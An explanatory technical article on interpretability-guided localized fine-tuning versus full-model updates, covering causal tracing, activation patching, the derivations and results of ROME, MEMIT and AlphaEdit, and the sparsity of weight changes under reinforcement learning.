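# Interpretability-guided localized fine-tuning versus full-model updates

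## Fine-tuning, causal localization and the measures of side effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Developers use it to teach a language model a task, correct a fact, change its manner or remove a dangerous ability. A full-model update may change every weight, while a localized update may change only a chosen subset of the weights or internal activations and leaves the rest frozen. Developers can choose the subset by habit, at random or through interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. They hope that if a few parts produce a behaviour, training only those parts will change the behaviour and little else. The benefit could come from the update's location or merely from its small size, so these are separate claims.

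### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model common in this research, has 28 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and does not overwrite it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write a layer as two additions, leaving out the normalization steps:

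$$x^{mid} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{next} = x^{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(x^{mid})$$

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of many attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head's query and key matrices determine how much it draws on each earlier token, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. An up-projection matrix expands the vector, often to four times its length, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and a down-projection matrix shrinks it back: $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_{up})W_{down}$. Many researchers interpret the MLP as a memory in which the up-projection detects a pattern, such as the name of a landmark, and the down-projection writes associated information into the residual stream. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT rely on this interpretation when they store a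 new fact in down-projection matrices. Superposition complicates this interpretation. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features share weights, and even a small set of weights may serve unrelated purposes.

Here, a component is any unit that a developer can train or freeze on its own. Depending on the study, it may be a whole MLP layer, a single attention head or, in *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a single weight matrix.

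### Full-model updates, freezing and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning starts from the trained weights $\Phi_0$ and adjusts them to raise the probability of the desired outputs. For prompts $x$ with target texts $y$, it maximizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to improve this sum, and moves every weight a little. Freezing a weight means not moving it. A frozen component can still behave differently after training because earlier components, which supply its input, may have changed. A localized change to the weights therefore does not guarantee a localized change in behaviour.

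LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the form of an update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and add the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$h = W_0x + BAx, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model, and a constant $\alpha/r$ scales the added term. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix dimension and uses rank 8. A square matrix of that size has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

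LoRA can alter many weights even though it trains few parameters. Once a developer merges $BA$ into $W_0$, all 16.8 million entries may change, and adapters on every matrix affect every layer. LoRA becomes a localized update only when someone chooses which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted attention matrices and froze the MLPs for simplicity and to save parameters, without using interpretability to make the choice.

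### How researchers single out components

Causal localization means intervening on a model component and measuring how the output changes. The basic technique is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with a pair of prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The experimenter then repeats this for every other component.

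The choice of second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. For example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that respond to the language, and might miss those that retrieve the city.

The direction of the patch also affects which components appear important. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can supply an answer, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so only denoising identifies them. When the answer needs both heads together, denoising one is not enough to restore it, and only noising shows that they matter. A sweep in one direction can therefore give a low score to a component that the behaviour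 uses, and a localized update based on that sweep will then freeze it.

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied to facts, is a denoising method with three runs. The clean run processes the prompt normally. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The restored run keeps the noise but puts back the clean activation at one token and layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a trace for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 with the subject noised. Suppose, to invent a value, that restoring the MLP outputs around some middle layer brings it back to 0.462. The tracing effect is then 0.462 − 0.001 = 0.461, and the fractional tracing effect, which divides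 by the whole loss, is

$$\frac{0.462 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = \frac{0.461}{0.922} = 0.50$$

A value of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and 1 means it fully recovered the original probability. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers together (ten in this trace, five by default in the study by Hase and colleagues), so a peak points to a region more than to a single layer.

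Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject. Hase and colleagues later found that tracing a fact is almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit.

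Causal tracing intervenes on activations, whereas training changes weights, so the place where information passes through need not be the best place to make a change. *Weight Patching* (2026) intervenes on parameters instead, scoring a component by the effect of the change that fine-tuning made to its weights. That requires a fine-tuned model, which somebody choosing where to train does not yet have. Another weakness of tracing is the noise it adds. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise, the model can recover the right answer by itself. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the corruption method and the metric can change the conclusions, and it recommends replacing tokens instead of adding noise.

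Exact patching is also expensive, since each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with activation $n(x)$ on the clean prompt and $n(x')$ on the corrupted one, and an output measure $\mathcal{L}$, the estimate is

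$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x)}$$

Attribution patching estimates an effect by multiplying the change in activation by the slope of the output. If an activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the slope is 0.4 (invented numbers), the estimated effect is −0.6. The formula assumes that the slope is constant, but it often changes with the activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with exact patching scores and found a weak match, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and effects overstated by a factor of about two. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network, so inspecting the patched component alone does not reveal it. Their second-order correction requires one more backward pass.

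The errors do seem to cluster. In an experiment on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes 80% of the test error to four components. Kramár and colleagues use the estimate as a first filter and then patch the top candidates exactly. This removes false positives but misses components that the estimate ranked too low to check, and they found many of those among the queries and keys of attention heads.

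Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. Chen and colleagues keep a connection between two weight matrices if patching it changes the output by more than a threshold. Larger searches use gradients to score the connections. One common method, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, so it relies less on the assumption that the gradient is constant. The researcher still sets the size of the circuit, either directly or through the threshold. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 800 components when they train Mistral-7B.

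A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a component's activations, without any intervention on the model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) uses a logistic regression on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as candidates. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a head, but not that the model uses it, so probing can guide a localized update but is not causal localization.

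With any of these methods, researchers usually examine the model once, before training, so the localization is static. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because examining a model that cannot yet do the task does not reveal which components will eventually do it.

### Reliability, generalization and collateral damage

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test model edits. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement for the model to adopt. One contains the false statement that the headquarters of Gazi University are in Glasgow, when they are in Ankara. That record's prompts illustrate the measures that the rest of the comparison depends on.

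- **Reliability** is how often the changed model gives the intended new output on the prompts it was trained on. After "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", it should continue with "Glasgow".
- **Generalization** is how far the change carries over to paraphrases, other formats and logical consequences. "Gazi University is headquartered in" should also lead to "Glasgow".
- **Collateral damage** is unwanted change in facts, skills or conduct that the update was not meant to touch. "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" should still lead to "Ankara".

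Studies measure the success of an edit in different ways. Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Hase and colleagues use a rewrite score, the gain in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible gain. If an edit raises the probability of the new answer, "Glasgow", from 0.001 to 0.30 while the old answer, "Ankara", falls to 0.20, Meng and colleagues would count it as a full success, but its rewrite score would be about 0.30.

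Damage is harder to measure, because the result depends on which prompts researchers test. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one MLP layer of GPT-2 XL on single facts and checked the model on two datasets. On zsRE, whose control questions concern unrelated facts, accuracy fell from 24.2% to 23.2%, which suggests little damage. On CounterFact, whose control prompts concern similar subjects, the share on which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Neither test detects some other kinds of damage. For example, after a constrained form of fine-tuning changed the model's location for Liberty Island to Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus.

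Low collateral damage means little by itself, because an update that barely changes the target behavior will also disturb little else. When Meng and colleagues capped how far each weight could move, the CounterFact control score recovered to 70.3%, but success on paraphrases dropped from 87.9% to 48.7%. A fair comparison of collateral damage therefore uses runs with similar reliability and generalization.

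### The four runs of a fair test

A successful localized update does not show that the localization was good because, as Hase and colleagues argue, the same change might have worked elsewhere in the network. Testing this requires comparing four runs on the same data: training all weights, training randomly chosen components, training the components chosen by interpretability, and training the best components found by trying them all.

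| Comparison | What the gap measures |
|---|---|
| All weights against random components | The effect of restricting the update, wherever it falls |
| Random components against chosen components | The effect of the interpretability method |
| Chosen components against the best found | What a better choice of location could still add |
| Random components against the best found | Whether location matters at all |

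Suppose the four runs are equally reliable and leave 50%, 70%, 72% and 80% of the control prompts intact, in the order just given (the figures are invented). Restricting the update then adds 20 points, and using interpretability to choose the components adds 2. The fourth run shows that another 8 were possible. A study that reported only the all-weights run and the run on the chosen components would find a 22-point gain and could easily credit all of it to interpretability.

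The random control has to match the chosen set in trainable weights as well as in number of matrices. In a model of width 4,096 whose MLPs expand the vector fourfold, an up-projection has about 67 million weights and a full query matrix about 17 million, so 20 random matrices can hold far more or far fewer trainable weights than 20 chosen ones. Chen and colleagues address this by keeping the same ratio of attention to MLP components in both runs. The control also needs several random draws, because a single draw may do well by chance.

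The training method matters as much as the sites. Wang and Veitch first steered Alpaca-7B towards truthful answers by adding a fixed vector at each selected head. The 16 heads picked by probing clearly beat 16 random draws of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong support for the localization. They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimized by training, and random heads often did as well as the probed ones. Both did about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. The likely explanation for the earlier gap is that the fixed vectors came from the same activation statistics as the probes, so the method favoured the heads that the probes had picked. (Their unrestricted run used LoRA on the attention output matrices alone, so it falls short of a full-model update as defined here.)

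Studies omit the search for the best components more often than any other run, and the obvious reason is the compute it takes. Researchers can try each of GPT-J's 28 layers in turn, but there are more than 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 heads out of 1,024, so they test components one at a time or test a sample. The best component or set they find also needs a second test on fresh prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Wang and Veitch sampled 24 single heads and optimized an edit at each. Five matched the unrestricted run, and none of those five had a high probing accuracy.

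## How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a local edit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change individual facts in a language model by editing MLP down-projection matrices in layers identified by causal tracing. Each method uses linear algebra to compute an edit that stores the new fact while changing each matrix's other outputs as little as possible. The argument for these localized updates is therefore partly a mathematical derivation, which needs no experiment but covers only the quantities in the equations.

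### The down-projection as a key-value memory

The key $k$ is the vector that enters an MLP's down-projection, and the value $v$ is the MLP's output. They are related by $v = Wk$, where $W$ is the down-projection matrix, written to multiply column vectors (the transpose of $W_{down}$ above). In GPT-J, a key has 16,384 entries and a value has 4,096.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each hidden neuron as one memory. The neuron detects a pattern, and its outgoing weights hold a vector that favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern. ROME instead treats the whole vector of hidden activations as a single key $k$, so a fact is a key-value pair $(k, v)$ and one matrix holds many pairs. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) had already applied this idea to the convolutional layers of image generators.

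Storing pairs in a matrix is easy when the keys have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ then returns every value exactly, because multiplying it by $k_j$ cancels all the terms except $v_j$. But a space of 16,384 dimensions has room for only 16,384 such keys. Beyond that number the keys must overlap, and the best a matrix can do is to minimize the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$, where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the stored keys and values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equation

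$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

ROME's derivation assumes that pretraining left $W$ at this minimum. This is a strong assumption because pretraining optimizes next-token prediction, not the recall error of any one matrix, but most of the result holds without it.

### From causal tracing to a layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which matrix to edit. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, restoring a single residual-stream vector at layer 15 and the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points of the probability that the noise had removed. To test whether MLPs were responsible, they repeated the restoration while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring a low layer then had no effect, but restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. So the early vector seems to matter because the middle MLPs process it and attention in later layers then copies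 the result to the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect found by tracing. Trial and error also supported the choice: when they ran ROME at each layer and token position, paraphrase performance peaked at layer 18 and the last subject token. Some facts did not fit the average pattern. In "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi", but ROME still takes its key from the final token. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If they are right, tracing identifies a suitable region of the network rather than the place where a particular fact is stored.

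### ROME's rank-one update

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. ROME first needs a key for the subject. It runs the model on text that ends in "Space Needle" and reads the hidden MLP activations at the last token. Earlier words affect these activations, so Meng and colleagues average over short random prefixes $x_j$ (20 of them in their implementation):

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

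Here $s$ is the subject. Without the prefixes, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. (The score is the harmonic mean of success on the edit itself, on its paraphrases and on prompts about similar subjects.)

Next comes the value, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. Gradient descent finds it by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{KL}\!\left(P_{m:=z}[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

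over $z$, where $m := z$ marks the replacement, $p$ is the prompt and $o^*$ is the new answer. The first term raises the probability of "Paris". The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to keep the model's continuations of $p'$, "Space Needle is a", close to what they were. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights. Ordinary optimization thus supplies the content of the edit, and the derivation concerns only how to write it into the matrix.

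To write it, ROME looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that recalls the old pairs as well as possible and the new pair exactly:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero:

$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the normal equation removes $V$, which is fortunate because nobody knows the stored values. Write $C = KK^\top$ and assume that it has an inverse. Then

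$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

where the constraint $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$. The change is the product of one column and one row, hence "rank-one". In GPT-J, 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers determine it, although, like a merged LoRA adapter, it can alter every weight in the matrix.

The stored keys are also unknown, but the formula needs only $C$, which is their uncentred covariance up to a constant factor that cancels. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys, which they collect by running the model on random Wikipedia articles and recording the key at every token, not just at subject names.

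Multiplying the change by any other key $k$ shows how much of the edit that key receives:

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = g(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edited key has $g = 1$, and a key with $g = 0$ keeps its old value exactly. The value of every other key shifts either in the same direction as the edited key's value or in the opposite direction.

Among all the changes to $W$ that turn $Wk_*$ into $v_*$, the same update also has the smallest average squared effect on the matrix's output over the sampled keys. This is a sounder way to state ROME's guarantee because it requires no assumption about what pretraining did to $W$. However, the guarantee covers only the size of the change in one layer's output, which does not reliably indicate whether the model's answers will change.

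### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a toy memory has keys with two coordinates, and the edited key is $k_* = (1, 0)$. If $C$ is the identity, the coordinates are uncorrelated in the sample and $g(k)$ is the first coordinate of $k$, so the key $(0.5, 1)$ receives half of the edit.

Now suppose that the coordinates tend to rise together:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & -2/3 \\ -2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

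Then $C^{-1}k_* = (4/3, -2/3)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 4/3$, so $g(k) = k_1 - 0.5\,k_2$.

| Key | Share of the edit, $C$ = identity | Share of the edit, off-diagonal covariance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |

With the covariance, the edit no longer changes the output for $(0.5, 1)$, but it moves the output for $(0, 1)$, which the simpler update left alone, by half of $v_* - Wk_*$ in the opposite direction. The average disturbance is still smaller. If $v_* - Wk_*$ has length 1, the mean squared disturbance over keys with this covariance is 0.75, compared with 1 for the update computed with the identity. ROME shifts the disturbance from common combinations of activations to rare ones, so the output for a rare key can change more than it would have without the correction.

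*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the rank-one update with another local edit, which installs the new association in a single spare hidden unit and is closer to the view of each neuron as a memory. Bringing the target word into the top ten predictions this way raised the loss on held-out text by 0.0016 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with 0.0681 for a rank-one update computed in closed form. ROME as published, with its optimized value, brought the target to first place but raised the loss by 0.611 nats. By this comparison, the covariance term is still the part of ROME worth keeping. Installing an association also uses up a spare unit, which a rank-one update does not need.

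### ROME's original results

Meng and colleagues tested single edits on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL. ROME's overall score was 89.2. The best competitor, fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight could move, scored 66.9. After ROME's edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. On 2,000 records in GPT-J, ROME scored 91.5 and the capped fine-tuning 68.7. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts generated after edits by the two methods. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

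We cannot credit these margins to the location alone, because ROME and the two fine-tuning baselines also computed the change differently. Each baseline trained only the down-projection of one layer, so neither was a full-model update. A search had placed them at layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL, while ROME edited layer 18. The results for Knowledge Neurons, another competitor, show that choosing a small site by interpretability is not sufficient. This method uses gradients to select roughly ten neurons or fewer and adds scaled word vectors to their outgoing weights. After its edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 28.7% of cases, barely more than the 22.2% of the unedited model.

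### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME's exact constraint suits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced it with a compromise so that they could write thousands of facts in one operation. Let $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. MEMIT minimizes the recall error on both sets together:

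$$\|\hat{W}K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

Write $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$. The normal equation for the combined set is

$$(W + \Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = M_0K_0^\top + M_1K_1^\top$$

Subtracting the old normal equation, $WK_0K_0^\top = M_0K_0^\top$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

$R$ is the difference between the target values for the new facts and the values the matrix currently returns. $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$ is again estimated from a sample, as $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^\top$. $\lambda$ acts like a count of old keys. It is typically set to 15,000, so a batch of 10,000 new facts is weighed against the equivalent of 15,000 old ones. Raising $\lambda$ preserves old outputs better but fits the new facts less accurately.

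For a single fact, MEMIT's change is ROME's multiplied by $a/(1+a)$, where $a = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. With the correlated covariance from the toy example as $C_0$, $a$ is 4/3 and the factor is 4/7, so the edited key receives 57% of the intended change, $(0, 1)$ receives −29% and $(0.5, 1)$ still receives none.

MEMIT makes up for part of such a shortfall by editing several layers. Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing experiment with frozen MLPs in GPT-J and found that the MLPs' contribution faded after layer 8, so they edit layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a residual-stream vector $z$ at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. The algorithm then works upwards from layer 3, assigning the MLP at each layer $l$ a fraction $1/(8 - l + 1)$ of the remaining gap between $z$ and the model's current vector. It solves the batch equation, changes the weights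 and runs the model again, because a change at one layer alters the keys at every later one. Layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 all of the rest. If each layer delivered its portion exactly, all six would contribute equally.

With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored 50.3, and its performance began to degrade at about 32 edits. Fine-tuning with weight decay scored 67.6. Its edits succeeded more often than MEMIT's (99.4% against 98.9%), but the model could no longer generate proper text. MEMIT also scored 82.0 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. With only a few edits, ROME generalized better to paraphrases than MEMIT did. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact constraint.

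### AlphaEdit: confining the change to unused directions

MEMIT balances old facts against new ones through $\lambda$. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) argues that editors tend to favour the new facts, so damage accumulates over a series of edits. It removes the trade-off by allowing only changes $\Delta$ that have no effect on the preserved keys $K_0$, so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$.

The method needs the directions in key space that the preserved keys do not use. $K_0$ has 100,000 columns, which makes it unwieldy, but $K_0K_0^\top$ is much smaller and has the same unused directions. AlphaEdit computes its eigenvectors, collects those with eigenvalue zero in a matrix $\hat{U}$, and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the preserved outputs as they were:

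$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Within this space AlphaEdit minimizes the error on the new facts, plus a penalty on the size of the change and another on its effect on $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits. With $R$ now the gap $V_1 - WK_1$ for the current batch, the solution resembles MEMIT's:

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

With one new fact and the penalties ignored, another key's share of the edit is $k_*^\top Pk \,/\, k_*^\top Pk_*$, which is ROME's formula with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. The more common a direction is, the less ROME uses it, whereas AlphaEdit either blocks a direction completely or leaves it unrestricted. If every preserved key in the toy memory lies along $(1, 1)$, the share becomes $k_1 - k_2$. The key $(1, 1)$ then receives none of the edit, but $(0, 1)$, which is outside the protected set, now receives the full edit with its sign reversed.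 If the preserved keys span both dimensions, even if only slightly in one, $P$ is zero and no edit is possible.

Real models come close to that last case. A sample of 100,000 keys in a 16,384-dimensional space will normally have some component in every direction, so the exact null space may contain nothing useful. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues no greater than $10^{-2}$ as zero. This makes room for edits but weakens the theorem's guarantee from no change to little change, even for the sampled keys.

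The AlphaEdit experiment made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. In LLaMA3 (8 billion parameters), the new answer became more likely than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases, against 65.7% and 64.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit also reports an average gain of 36.7% from adding its projection, a single line of code, to existing editors. However, the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model preferred the correct answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT did worse, at 51.6%, but the loss is still large given AlphaEdit's theorem that preserved knowledge stays intact. The keys of those subjects may lie outside the protected set, or small leaks through the cut-off may add up over 2,000 edits. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

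Using the released code, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success, paraphrase and similar-subject figures as the original paper. On Gemma-2, which the original paper did not test, the success rate reached only 45.3%. They trace this to an extra normalization that Gemma-2 applies to the MLP's output. The normalization changes the vector written into the down-projection before it reaches the residual stream, whereas the calculation of the target value assumes that the vector is added unchanged.

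GPT-J is the one model on which all three original papers reported CounterFact results:

| Method | Edits in the model | New answer preferred | Same, on paraphrases | True answer preferred for similar subjects, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 83.0% → 78.9% |
| MEMIT | 10,000 in one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 83.5% → 73.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 99.8% | 96.4% | 83.1% → 75.5% |

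The rows do not rank the methods, because the number of edits differs so much.

### Where the guarantees stop

All three methods protect keys like those in the sample of ordinary text. The average disturbance can be tiny even when a particular neighbour is disturbed a lot. If the key for another Seattle landmark resembles the Space Needle's, the edit may apply to it almost in full, and a few such keys hardly affect an average over 100,000 tokens. CounterFact tests similar subjects for this reason.

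Other facts about the edited subject have even less protection. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model computes the key at the word "Needle", before it processes the words that specify which fact is requested. A prompt that starts with the same words but asks for the tower's height or architect produces the same key, and so receives the full change. Only the KL term in the search for $v_*$ counters this, and it covers a single prompt. Some of the texts that Meng and colleagues generated show the side effects. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a long-time standard for Microsoft Office.

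The equations also don't represent what follows from a fact. Some consequences appear anyway because later layers process the new value. For example, after ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it placed Loch Lomond nearby. Other consequences are unreliable because they depend on different keys. The prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" uses the key for Seattle, which an edit to the Space Needle's key is not meant to change. Meng and colleagues say that changing the association in both directions takes two edits.

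A guarantee for one edit does not extend to a long series. Each ROME edit uses the same $C$ to minimize its own disturbance, and no term protects the facts written by earlier edits. If the changes point in unrelated directions, their mean squared disturbances add up, so 1,000 edits of equal size disturb the layer 1,000 times as much as one by this measure. Edits in lower layers also change the keys in higher layers, which makes the original sample less representative. AlphaEdit adds a penalty for disturbing earlier edits, but it computes $P$ only once, so $P$ does not reflect the changed keys. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT broke down after about 1,400 successive edits to GPT-J, and Suresh and Hariharan saw AlphaEdit degrade by about 5,000.

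The derivations also take the layer as given. $C$ or $P$ can be estimated for any down-projection in the network, and the same guarantee then holds there, so the algebra is not evidence that tracing picked the right layer. Later work gives reason to doubt that it did. Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly helps, *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) chose layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J after testing the alternatives, and Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, achieved near-perfect reliability by fine-tuning almost any module in any layer.

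## What full-model training changes, and why its effects spread

Full-model training often changes a model's weights less than one might expect, but the effects spread widely. Researchers can check how much changes by comparing the model's weights and activations before and after training. This matters because restricting training by hand would gain little if full-model training already changed only a small part of the network.

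### Sparse updates under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates its own answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

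Nearly every matrix in every layer changed to a similar degree, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. Freezing whole layers would therefore freeze many weights that reinforcement learning normally changes. The changes also had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, unlike LoRA updates, which are low-rank.

The share of weights that change seems to depend more on the source of the training texts than on the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to answers the model had generated itself, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the pairs came from outside the model's usual output.

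### How much of the sparsity is rounding

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.000078 for a weight of 0.02. A typical training step at their learning rate moves a weight by about 0.000003, so changing the stored value takes about 26 steps in the same direction. In their runs on five models, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. A 32-bit copy of the weights accumulates the small changes, so rounding hides a smaller share of the changes over a whole run than in a single step.

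Two further experiments support this explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a 32-bit format, and the models performed identically but showed no sparsity. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also recounted the changed weights with a tolerance proportional to each weight's size. Reinforcement learning still left more of the stored weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%), but this doesn't mean that the unchanged weights were of no use in training.

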